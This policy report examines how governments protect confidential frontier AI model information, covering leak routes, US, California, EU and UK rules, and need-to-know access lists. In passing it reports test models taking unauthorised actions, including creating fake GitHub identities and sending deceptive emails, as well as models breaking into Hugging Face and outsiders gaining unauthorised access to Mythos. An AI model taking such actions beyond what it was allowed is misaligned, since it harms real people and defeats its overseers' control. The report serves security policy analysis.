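# Need-to-know access lists and insider-risk safeguards for government handling of frontier AI model information

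## What governments learn about frontier models and how it can leak

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, and only a few companies build them. Government specialists now examine some of these models before release, partly to find out whether they could help someone attack computer networks or make a biological weapon. In the United States, the companies' main point of contact for this testing is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which added a voluntary scheme for models with strong hacking abilities.

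Officials who do this work learn things that outsiders would pay for or steal. In this report, "model information" means anything non-public that a developer gives or shows a government about a model, from a login to a launch date. These items differ greatly in size, and a safeguard that works for one can be useless for another. For example, a rule that stops officials from copying very large files doesn't prevent an official from repeating a sentence she remembers.

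### Kinds of model information

| Kind | What an outsider could do with it | Size | Can a person carry it in their head? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query access to an unreleased model | Use its abilities before defenders have prepared; study its answers in order to imitate it | A password or key | The model, no; a password or web address, yes |
| Access with safeguards reduced | Get help that the public version would refuse | A password or key | As above |
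| Weights | Run and alter the model without the developer | About two terabytes for a trillion weights at two bytes each | No |
| Training methods | Build better models of one's own | From one sentence to tens of thousands of lines of code | Often |
| Security arrangements | Plan a break-in | A few pages, or one naming habit | The useful parts, yes |
| Test results | Learn what the model is good at attacking; trade shares; measure a rival | From one score to a long report | The headline results, yes |
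| Release dates | Bet, trade, or time a competing launch | One date | Yes |
| Customer lists | Pick the weakest company that has access; court a rival's clients | Dozens of names | Mostly |

Query access means being able to send a model questions and read its answers without holding a copy of it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 40 companies access to Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that members of a private online chat were using the model on the day Anthropic announced it. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where the model was located from details of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, a training startup. Those details and one contractor's access were enough to use the model without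 stealing a copy of it. The group reportedly did not use Mythos for attacks, though it could have tried. Mozilla had used a preview of the model to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser.

A government tester's login may be more dangerous in the wrong hands than a customer's, because it can give access to a model with reduced or removed safeguards. NIST reports that developers frequently provide such versions to CAISI because testers need to see the full range of what the model can do. If the safeguards make a model refuse every request, testers cannot tell whether it lacks an ability or the safeguards are hiding it.

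Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights file and suitable computers can run the model without the developer, and the developer cannot get the file back. The file would fit on a portable drive, but no one could memorize it, so a developer can keep it on a few guarded servers and monitor what leaves them.

Training methods are much harder to confine than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, distinguishes protecting weights from protecting "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. In an earlier RAND report on weights, the second of five security levels requires that weights be kept on servers and never on laptops, which eliminates whole categories of attack. There is no equivalent rule for an insight,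 because it exists at once in code, documents, messages between colleagues and the heads of the people who worked on it.

Stolen weights give a thief one finished model, while a stolen method can improve every model its new owner trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that uses people's ratings of a model's answers to make it more useful. A company that had obtained it before publication could have improved each of its own models from then on. The researchers also cite an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. However, someone without the computers, data and engineers to use a stolen method can only sell it on.

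The amount of information leaked is also no guide to its value. RAND's workshop participants thought that the idea behind the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. An official who has heard a training method explained cannot be made to forget it. Testing a model's hacking ability requires the model but usually not the training method, so the simplest protection is often for the developer not to explain the method.

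Users with access to one component of a model may also be able to extract information about another, as Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) point out in *Position Paper*. Weights, for instance, can reveal some of the methods that produced them.

The information in the last three rows of the table is the easiest to turn into money, though it seems minor compared with the rest. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally made public a draft blog post that described Mythos as far ahead of any other model in cyber capabilities (Fortune, 2026). Shares in the security companies CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler were each down more than 5% on the afternoon of 27 March (ShareCompare, 2026). Anyone who had read the draft a day earlier could have bet against those shares.

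People already bet on when AI models will be released. The Information reported that four accounts on Polymarket, a betting site, together made over $13,000 by betting on when OpenAI would release a new model, which turned out to be GPT-5.2. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI later fired an employee for using confidential information on such markets, and that a data company flagged 77 suspicious positions on OpenAI-related events. Suspicious timing doesn't prove inside knowledge, and these cases concern company staff, but government employees have the same opportunity. In a case unrelated to AI, a federally employed teleprompter operator appears to have made about $90,000 by trading on the president's speeches, according to Law360's *Kalshi Says Gov't Employee Traded On Trump Speeches*.

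Customer lists matter because few companies get early access to the most advanced models, and a thief who knows which ones do can look for the one with the worst security. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* says membership in the US "trusted partner" programme, which gives chosen companies this access, may be one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America.

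### Why governments ask and developers hesitate

Officials who can't access a model themselves have to rely on the developer's claims about what it can do. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that officials' concern grew in 2026 after Anthropic warned that Mythos was good at finding software flaws that malicious hackers could exploit. Testing a model before release gives the government time to warn the owners of vulnerable systems and to ask the developer for changes while they are still easy to make.

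Developers worry first about theft. The law firm Wilson Sonsini observes that the order's 30-day window for early access puts a pre-release copy of a frontier model in federal hands. This adds avoidable risk, since a developer can let officials query a model that stays on its own servers. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), reports that officials who get early access must meet "appropriate" requirements on secrecy, computer security, insider risk, the developer's intellectual property and permitted uses of the model. But a legal analysis on Mondaq notes that the order left the specifics, including safeguards for weights and trade secrets, to be settled during implementation.

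Favouritism is another concern. The administration finished its framework for these reviews in August 2026 and previewed it to selected companies, but mostly left out smaller and open-source developers, according to The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (2026). A developer that was left out has reason to wonder who else will hear what it tells the government, and an official who tests models from several competitors could unintentionally pass one company's methods to another.

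Officials may also use what they learn from testing to control who can use a model. A CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), describes the administration deciding which companies could have the newest models, a choice developers had previously made. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve releases. Yet OpenAI had said in June that only customers approved by the administration could use its new model. O'Brien reports that the company also said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default. Once officials can use test results to decide who may buy a model, its developer has a commercial reason to share less with them.

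*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, lists theft of intellectual property, tampering with models and their use as weapons among the dangers of giving outsiders access. Its first recommendation is still that security concerns should not stop evaluations that matter for safety. That seems right, provided somebody makes the access secure.

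### Four ways information gets out

Security planners think most about deliberate theft. RAND gathered the views of 20 specialists, who rated human intelligence methods, such as recruiting or deceiving an employee, as highly feasible for attackers at every skill level. These ratings are expert judgements rather than incident counts, but they fit the Mythos case fairly well, since access came partly through a contractor.

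Someone may also leak to the press or a rival, for reasons that can have little to do with money. In September 2026, Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* relayed a Politico story that the White House wanted new models kept from British testers until a US review. Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. The official therefore disclosed two companies' release arrangements, probably without using any system that a security team would monitor.

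People can also leak information through carelessness, without any motive. In July 2025 Marko Elez, an employee of the US government's DOGE unit, published code that contained a private key to models from Elon Musk's company xAI. The key gave access to at least 52 models and still worked after the code was removed, KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported. It is unclear whether Elez held the key for government work. In May 2026 KrebsOnSecurity reported that a contractor for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had left credentials for government cloud accounts and many internal systems in a public archive. CISA is one of the agencies that the June order charged with developing the tests for frontier models.

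The last route is onward sharing that each recipient thinks is permitted. Evaluators from across government may take part in CAISI's tests, and they give feedback through a group of interagency experts called the TRAINS Taskforce. Suppose a tester describes a result to a colleague on such a group. The colleague puts it in a briefing for her own department, which passes the briefing to an allied government under an existing agreement. The developer agreed only to the first step and has now lost track of its information. The number of people with access is enough to make this hard to avoid. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, estimated that access for 40 companies probably meant access for thousands of people.

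Most of these cases fall under insider risk, the chance that someone with authorised access causes harm, on purpose or by mistake. US policy documents often use the term "insider threat", which suggests malice, but the category also includes careless contractors and officials who bet on a model's release date without telling anyone what they know.

### Trade secrets, CUI and classified information

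Most model information begins as a trade secret, meaning business information that is valuable because others do not have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. US agencies also use the labels "classified" and "controlled unclassified information" (CUI). Classified information is what the government has formally marked as damaging to national security if disclosed. CUI is unclassified information that a law, rule or policy requires agencies to protect, and it can include a company's proprietary data.

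Neither label applies automatically when a developer sends a document to an agency. US officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, and an official with classification authority has to judge that disclosure would cause damage. For CUI, an agency has to recognise that the document falls into a protected category and mark it. Trade secret laws still apply to an unmarked document, but the official who receives it may not be able to tell from the document how to store it or whom to tell. Test results are the most likely exception, because the June order calls for a classified benchmarking process. A score from that process may be classified as soon as a government tester records it, even though the model belongs to a company.

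### The working parts of a safeguard

Because the labels come late or not at all, developers and agencies need arrangements that work without them. Five such arrangements recur, and RAND's benchmarks include a version of each for companies that want to protect their own methods.

An access list names the people who may see a defined body of information and records the dates on which each person joined and left the list. Each entry reflects a need-to-know decision that the person requires the information for an authorised government task. RAND introduces access lists at the second of its five security levels, among measures it considers cheap.

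A written obligation is a signed duty that sets out how an agency or individual must use, keep secret, return and destroy information. It specifies in advance whether the information can be shared onward, for example whether a tester may brief a colleague in another department.

Developer-specified controls are the model owner's conditions on accounts, devices, locations and copying. Access logs record who opened, queried, copied or moved what, and when. Together they can reveal that someone used a borrowed password, but they can't detect an official describing a test result in conversation.

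Destruction means deleting or returning the material once the task is over, so that a forgotten copy cannot leak years later. Agencies cannot promise this unconditionally, because much of what they receive or write while doing public business is a federal record, which they may destroy only under approved schedules.

Governments can vet staff before giving them access and then monitor government systems for unusual behaviour. RAND adds screening of new hires and behavioural monitoring at its third security level, which is meant to stop criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees. When an official already knows a release date or a training trick by heart, vetting and the signed promise not to disclose it are the main safeguards.

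## Rules on official access in the United States, California, the EU and the UK

US agencies make different promises to developers in return for access to unreleased models. CAISI works under agreements with individual companies, while the NSA and several other bodies work under the June 2026 executive order and a framework that the White House has kept secret. California and the European Union have put their promises into public statutes. The United Kingdom relies mostly on companies' consent.

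### CAISI's agreements with developers

The oldest US arrangement dates from August 2024, when CAISI, then named the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), these agreements let NIST examine each company's major new models before and after release. They did not provide for public reporting on the tests or cover other frontier developers. The James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida, notes that many other leading labs later agreed to testing before deployment. Tech Jacks Solutions, an industry website, counts five companies with agreements.

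Public descriptions of the agreements mostly cover what CAISI may test and when. They do not cover who in the government may read the results or what CAISI does with its notes after a test. A company that signed an agreement presumably knows both, since it could refuse access until it was satisfied. A private agreement could therefore protect a developer better than any of the published rules below, but outsiders cannot check, including smaller developers that want to know what terms their larger rivals obtained.

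Tech Jacks Solutions points out that the agreements are also separate from the executive order. If a developer sends the same model to CAISI and the NSA, the two agencies may have different duties to the developer. For example, a CAISI engineer could have promised not to pass on a test result that a counterpart at the NSA also has but never promised to keep confidential.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

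Tech Jacks Solutions reports that an early draft of the order required a 90-day government review before release, and that the White House pulled this draft on 21 May 2026. The version President Trump signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes participation voluntary and gives the government up to 30 days. One clause bars reading section 3 as permission to create a mandatory licence for new models.

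Section 3 tells the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War (acting through the director of the NSA) and the Secretary of Homeland Security (acting through the director of CISA) to design the framework. They must work with AI developers and consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, and the Commerce Department, acting through NIST. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, therefore has only an advisory role, although it has dealt with developers' confidential models since 2024. The NSA has a much bigger role because its director decides which models count as covered frontier models. In August, a senior NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026).

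At least six offices therefore have some claim to information about a covered model, not counting the other agencies that the order allows the designers to involve. The order doesn't divide the information among them. For example, the Treasury could reasonably want to know whether a model threatens banks, but it has little need for a login to the model.

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered, give officials access to it, and help choose the trusted partners who receive it next. The government's access comes before the planned release to those partners, although press accounts such as *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) often describe it as coming before public release. Because trusted partners get a model before the public does, officials may have to keep quiet about it for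 considerably longer than 30 days. The order caps the period of access but contains no instructions for handling files, test results and notes afterwards.

The conditions on this access take up a single line. The White House order makes officials meet "appropriate" requirements, which it names but does not define. In their ordinary meanings, the terms cover five kinds:

- **Confidentiality:** keeping model information from people who have no authority to see it.
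- **Cybersecurity:** protecting the computers and accounts through which officials reach the model.
- **Insider risk:** vetting the officials, for instance, and monitoring how they use government systems.
- **Intellectual-property protection and use:** keeping a developer's methods its own and restricting what officials do with them.
- **Nondisclosure:** a promise, normally signed, not to reveal what one has learned.

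How many items the order lists is debatable, because a comma separates "intellectual-property protection" from "use". If the two belong together, the order limits what officials may do with a company's trade secrets. If "use" stands alone, the order could also limit what they do with the model itself, and a developer could ask the NSA to promise not to use an unreleased model in its own hacking operations. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine treats permitted uses as a separate item. That reading favors developers, but only an agreement that spells out the permitted uses would settle the question.

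The word "appropriate" leaves even more room for argument, because the order doesn't name a security standard or specify who decides whether a requirement is strict enough. It also doesn't mention access lists, logs, or the return or destruction of material. Section 5 includes the usual disclaimer that the order creates no right enforceable in court against the government or its employees. A developer whose release date leaked from a federal office could sue only under a signed agreement or some other law. For now, the list is best treated as a set of topics to negotiate.

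The Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, notes that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target. It adds that participating companies may face more probing questions about their models' architecture, their training data and the results of their own attack tests. The answers could include training methods, which testers often don't need, so a developer has good reason to decide in advance which questions it will answer.

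Three days after the order, however, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 directed national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". The memorandum concerns the use of AI in their work rather than the testing of unreleased models, but some of the same people are likely to deal with both. An analyst told to adopt frontier AI quickly may sit near a colleague who is testing an unreleased model, and they need a rule about what they can share.

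### The unpublished framework of August 2026

The order gave the designers until 1 August to produce the framework. On 3 August a White House official said they had finished on time, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House would not describe the contents or name anyone who had seen them, though Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia attended a meeting to review the document, Forlini reports. Nearly everything the public knows about the contents comes from unnamed people briefed on such meetings, so the details could be incomplete or garbled.

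Most of the reported details on handling come from Axios' *Scoop*, an article on the framework's contents. During the 30-day review, the models would be kept in high-security environments, and detailed logs of who accessed them would be required. Officials from various parts of the administration would take part in the review, rather than a single office. The framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and excludes open models. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models close to release rather than early versions.

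The logs are the most reassuring item, since the order itself doesn't require any. Late submission also helps, because officials learn less about a company's unfinished research and have less time to leak a release date. But a review that involves several offices needs a longer access list. Axios also doesn't specify who would run the high-security environments. If the developer runs them, officials can query the model there without the weights leaving. If a government agency runs them, the developer has to hand over a copy of the weights and trust the agency's logs.

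The same article says that during the review "employees would be limited from accessing models", but doesn't specify whose employees. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, a Fortune newsletter, thought the line seemed to mean the company's own staff, who would have less access to their model while the government evaluated it. She connected this with a wider concern about what companies do with unreleased models internally. That concern had grown since July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others.

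The line could also refer to government employees, and that reading fits the order better. Section 3 attaches its insider-risk requirement to the government's access, and Axios placed the line beside the points about storage and logs. Developers also use unreleased models in their own research, so they would have had a strong reason to reject a voluntary scheme that prevented this. But Axios calls the government's reviewers "administration officials" a few lines later, which gives Nolan some support. Until somebody publishes the sentence itself, a developer shouldn't count on it to restrict federal staff.

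People in the industry seem to know little more. Axios' *Scoop*, a later article on the framework's lack of public incident reporting, lists "who has access to or reviews the models" among the questions that sources considered unanswered. Companies had sent back edits to a draft, but at the August meeting the White House did not let them scan or photograph the document. They have been relying largely on memory, which makes it hard to hold an official to a promise. If a tester copied a result into a briefing for another department, the developer's lawyers would have no text to cite as proof that she had broken a rule.

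The White House has still not released the text, and no leaked copy appears to have surfaced. In October the government refused to hand it over in a freedom-of-information lawsuit, but had to describe what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports from that description that the document is titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", is dated 31 July 2026 and is seven pages long. That is short for a document that has to define covered models, organise a review and cover five kinds of security requirement. Any detailed rules on accounts, logs and deletion are probably in separate agreements with each company.

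Defenders of the secrecy have cited national security and said that the document is still evolving, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told the outlet that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. His distinction suits handling rules well, because a hostile government could learn from the benchmark which abilities worry the NSA most but would gain very little from learning that agencies must keep a list of their testers.

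How much a developer can demand also depends on whether it can realistically refuse to take part. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Its main evidence comes from June. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public use. Two weeks later, OpenAI restricted its launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The think tank concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Even so, a company that has just seen a rival lose its best product is likely to accept weaker promises about logs and deletion than it otherwise would.

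### Two bills in Congress

The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), Senator Mark Warner's bill S.5061, would require companies to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release. The access would include the weights, configuration files and software the NSA needs to run the model itself, whereas the executive order does not prevent a developer from offering only a login to a model on its own servers. A company that failed to comply would have seven days to correct the failure and could then face a fine of at least $100,000 a day.

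The bill would not require the NSA to approve the model or the company to fix any problems the tests found. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, notes that the bill also doesn't specify what happens if the tests take longer than 21 days, how to resolve a disagreement about the results, or how a company would take part in a classified review. Without a way to participate, a developer could be unable to find out what officials had concluded about its model.

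The bill sets few rules for handling model weights, although it would give the NSA some of the most valuable files in the industry. Section 3, which contains the duty to give access, provides for testing in a "secure environment" and requires the NSA to limit what researchers publish as far as necessary to protect classified or proprietary information. It doesn't require a list of named officials, access logs, or deletion of the weights after testing. Under its provision on insider risk, a new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board would develop ways for developers to evaluate risks from their own staff. NSA employees who receive the weights would presumably remain under the agency's existing rules.

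The bill would also give more people access. Operators of critical infrastructure, and companies that maintain their systems, could use an NSA test-bed to find out how an unreleased model affects those systems. Other federal agencies could use the test-bed if they covered the cost. This could be valuable for defence, since a power company would rather discover a weakness before the public has the model. But thousands of people outside the NSA could eventually have a reason to request access.

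The Board would include outside experts, some affiliated with AI developers. Members would need security clearances, and the Commerce Secretary could close meetings that dealt with proprietary business information. A closed meeting could still expose one company's secrets to a rival's employee. The bill would require members to disclose their jobs and financial ties, and to stay out of deliberations that would directly and materially benefit them or their employer, but hearing about a competitor's model might not count as such a benefit. King & Spalding considers the bill unlikely to pass in its current form before this Congress ends, so there is time to add the missing rules to a later version.

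The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would rely more on private inspectors. Licensed organisations would assess the safety practices of the very largest developers and report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security (U.S. House of Representatives, *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act*, 2026). The confidentiality provision in the bill's rulemaking section leaves the rules to the Under Secretary, who would have 180 days to establish a secure method for submitting the reports and other sensitive information, and a process for handling that information securely and protecting trade secrets.

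Leaving this to regulation has one clear advantage over the August framework, which is that small developers could object to a weak deletion rule before it took effect. The Under Secretary would have to follow the ordinary federal rulemaking procedure, which generally involves publishing a proposal and inviting comments. The bill also allows state attorneys general to opt in to receiving some of the reports over a secure channel. Each one who opted in would add another office of potential readers, and the rulemaking section leaves open whether those offices must keep access lists.

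### California's need-to-know rule

California already has the kind of rule that the federal order lacks. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires large frontier developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to assess whether their internal use of a model could lead to catastrophe. They must send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they specify another reasonable schedule. The office must do whatever is necessary to keep unauthorised people away from the reports, and even its own staff may read them only if they have a "specific need to know" the contents.

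The word "specific" is useful because it prevents a manager from arguing that everyone who handles emergencies has a general need to know about them. But the statute doesn't require the office to write down who has access, collect signatures, keep logs or delete old summaries. It sets fines of up to $1 million for developers that break the reporting rules but no fine for the office if it mishandles a report.

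The need-to-know rule covers only reports related to internal use. Developers must separately report critical safety incidents, such as a theft of weights that leads to someone's death. The Attorney General or the emergency office may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies if they "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. This provision doesn't mention the quarterly summaries, which suggests legislators expected them to stay within the office. A report of an incident during internal use could fall under both rules, and the statute doesn't specify which would prevail. Both types of report are exempt from the state's public records law.

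California has an easier job than the NSA because it receives summaries rather than models. A summary can still reveal that a company is running a powerful system it hasn't announced, which would be useful to a rival or an investor. Federal arrangements could also override California's. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, so a federal agency could perhaps agree terms with a developer that keep a risk assessment from California altogether. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors list SB 53 among the state laws that their bill would partly displace.

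### Article 78 of the EU AI Act

EU law goes further than US federal or California law. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models. Axios notes that providers of the most powerful models must also report serious incidents. Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate a model if documents aren't enough to establish whether the developer is complying, or if it needs to investigate a serious risk. It can request access through an interface or other technical means, including access to source code. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses.

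Under Article 78, the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act must protect the intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets they obtain, expressly including source code. An outside expert whom the Commission appoints therefore has the same duty of confidentiality as a permanent official.

The authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risks and exercising their powers. They must have adequate and effective cybersecurity measures and delete the data as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it.

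The necessity rule in Article 78 gives a developer grounds to ask why an agency wants to know about a training method, and to send a narrower answer. An access list only controls who in the agency may read about the method after the developer has sent it. The deletion duty is equally valuable, since neither the executive order nor SB 53 has one. It is subject to other EU and national law, so a rule on public archives could still delay deletion. It applies to data that the authorities have collected, and may not cover an official's own notes and conclusions.

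Article 78 is much less precise about what happens inside an agency. It does not require named access lists, individual signatures or logs, and it gives the developer no role in setting the controls. It requires security clearances only for staff who inspect certain technical files belonging to police, immigration and asylum authorities. The Commission and member states may also exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU where necessary, if they have an agreement that guarantees "an adequate level of confidentiality". That level might be weaker than the strict conditions a developer had negotiated with the Commission.

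### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain set up its AI Security Institute within a government department and gave it no legal power to demand a model, so it has depended on developers' consent for access. The government has published memoranda of understanding with companies including Anthropic and OpenAI, but these are voluntary and set out broad aims for cooperation. They do not specify who at the institute may log in to an unreleased model, or when its staff must delete what they collected.

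An incident in July 2026 shows some of the access that British testers have had. The institute was testing how well Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could hack. Nolan reports that staff deliberately gave the models internet access and turned off key cyber-safety classifiers, which are meant to catch dangerous hacking requests. The models then took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. The models created fake identities on the software site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The institute is now building new network controls and real-time monitoring to catch such behaviour earlier.

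British testers, like CAISI's, have therefore had models with some safeguards switched off. The planned monitoring suggests that the institute's existing systems could not alert staff quickly enough. The models caused this incident without any disloyal official being involved, but slow monitoring could also let a tester who misused a login do a lot of damage before anybody read the log.

Developers' promises to the British may also depend on the US government. In September, the White House reportedly wanted new models kept from British testers until the US had reviewed them. Axios reported in August that it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) wrote that it was still an open question in October whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's own safeguards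 will matter less, because the institute will have fewer unreleased models to protect.

The table compares these arrangements with the five parts of a safeguard, counting controls and logs as one. "None" means the published text or section contains no such rule. "Not public" means outsiders cannot tell whether there is one. The entries for the August framework are based only on press reports.

| Regime | Access list | Written obligation | Controls and logs | Return or destruction | Vetting and monitoring of officials |
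|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Not public | Yes, between agency and company; detailed terms not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Executive Order 14409, section 3 | None | Calls for confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements | Calls for cybersecurity requirements; no mention of logs | None | Calls for insider-risk requirements |
| August 2026 framework | Not public; sources unsure who has access | Not public | Secure storage and detailed logs, according to Axios | Not public | Not public; the limit on "employees" is ambiguous |
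| S.5061, section 3 (bill) | None | Terms of use for researchers | Secure test environment; no mention of logs | None | Clearances for Board members only |
| FRONTIER Act, section 3 (bill) | None | None; trade-secret protection left to regulations | Secure submission and processing, with details left to regulations | None | None |
| California SB 53 | Need-to-know limit, but no named list | Duty on the office; no individual signature | General duty to prevent unauthorised access | None | None |
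| EU AI Act, Article 78 | None; officials may request only necessary data | Legal duty on everyone involved; no individual signature | Cybersecurity duty; no mention of logs | Deletion once the data is no longer needed | Clearances for certain police and migration files only |
| UK AI Security Institute | Not public | Voluntary memoranda with some companies | Real-time monitoring under construction | Not public | Not public |

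## Who may see the information: need-to-know and named access lists

None of the published rules in the table above, including California's need-to-know clause, requires a named access list. Without one, an office may be unable to tell a developer who had read its file after a leak. Keeping a list also requires someone to decide whether each person should have access.

### From the first request to the last day

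Suppose a developer lets CAISI test how well an unreleased model finds software flaws. A well-run list for that test would work like this:

1. An official defines the body of information. "Everything about the model" is too broad. "Answers from the test account, scores and testers' notes" is better, and it leaves out the training method, which the testers don't need.
2. A sponsor, usually the head of the test team, writes down what each person will do and which parts of the information the task requires.
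3. A different official decides whether the task is authorised and whether the person could do it with less. A team leader in a hurry would be inclined to approve everyone.
4. The person attends a briefing on the rules and signs a written obligation.
5. An administrator opens the account and records the date.
6. Someone goes through the list at fixed intervals and asks each sponsor whether the task is still going on.
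7. When the task ends or the person changes jobs, the administrator closes the account and records that date too. The name moves to a record of past readers, because a leak may come to light a year later.

The information an access list covers is hard to define. One source quoted in Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* said that the August framework more or less assumes companies will know a new frontier model when they make one. If a company and an agency disagree about whether a retrained version counts as the same model, they will also disagree about whether the list covers it. The White House order also lets officials share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", not just the model's own developer. A list for test results should therefore specify whether anyone outside government can join it.

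### Need-to-know and "lawful government purpose"

US officials already make such decisions about classified information. The rules are in Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009 and which the Information Security Oversight Office's *Classified National Security Information* (2009) reproduces. A person may have access to classified information on three conditions:

- An agency head, or someone acting for the agency head, has found the person eligible.
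- The person has signed an approved nondisclosure agreement.
- The person has a need to know the information.

A security clearance satisfies only the eligibility condition. It is a judgement about a person and can last for years, while need-to-know depends on what the person is working on. The order defines need-to-know as a determination within the executive branch that someone "requires access to specific classified information" to perform or assist in a "lawful and authorized governmental function". The word "requires" excludes an official who is only interested in the information, but "assist" can include translators and computer staff. An older executive order, *Access to Classified Information*, requires a "demonstrated" need, so whoever wants access must show that they need it.

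Executive Order 13526 requires agencies to prevent unnecessary access to classified information and to establish that a need exists before they start clearing anyone. It also requires them to make the information accessible "to the maximum extent possible" to people who meet the three conditions. These requirements can conflict, and two careful officials could reach different decisions about the same analyst, so it helps to have the reasons in writing.

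The test for sharing CUI is weaker than need-to-know. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) requires a holder of CUI to reasonably expect that every intended recipient has a "lawful Government purpose" for receiving it, but not to show that the recipient needs it. For example, a Treasury analyst who studies threats to banks has a lawful purpose for reading a CAISI report on a model's hacking capabilities, but she probably doesn't need the pages on how the developer's safeguards work. An official applying need-to-know would remove those pages, while under the CUI test a colleague could forward her the whole report.

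The National Archives' *CUI Registry*, the official catalogue of CUI categories and markings, encourages sharing that meets the test and treats needless restriction as contrary to the programme's goals. This policy is reasonable for most government paperwork, but much of what a developer hands over will be CUI at most, so the weaker test will apply unless an agreement or marking sets a stricter one.

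### Three lists already in use

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a problem much like CAISI's. The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) requires chemical companies to send the agency formulas and financial information that their competitors would like to see. The EPA keeps a list of everyone authorised to read this material. Its *Request for Contractor Access to TSCA Confidential Business Information (CBI)*, a filing about the paperwork involved, explains how contractors' employees get onto the list.

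Special access programmes apply stricter controls to classified information that faces an exceptional threat. Each keeps a roster of the people it has "read in". For controlled unclassified information (CUI), an agency can mark a document "DL ONLY", which limits it to the recipients on an attached dissemination list.

| Step | EPA chemical-data list | Special access programme | CUI dissemination list |
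|---|---|---|---|
| Define the information | Types of confidential data, by section of the Act | A specific class of classified information | The marked document |
| State the task | Applicant gives a justification on a form; a supervisor or the EPA's contract representative signs | Left to each programme's rules | No separate step |
| Decide | A document control officer in the chemicals office has final approval | Officials apply the three conditions and the programme's extra ones | The agency that designated the document as CUI |
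| Brief and sign | Security briefing and signed form | Training and a nondisclosure agreement at least | Not part of the marking |
| Open access | Name goes into a tracking system | Name goes on the roster | Reader receives the document |
| Review | Monthly, with yearly renewal | Agency head reviews the whole programme yearly | No fixed date |
| Remove | Control officers delete names after the monthly review | Left to each programme's rules | Agency changes the list, but earlier copies remain |

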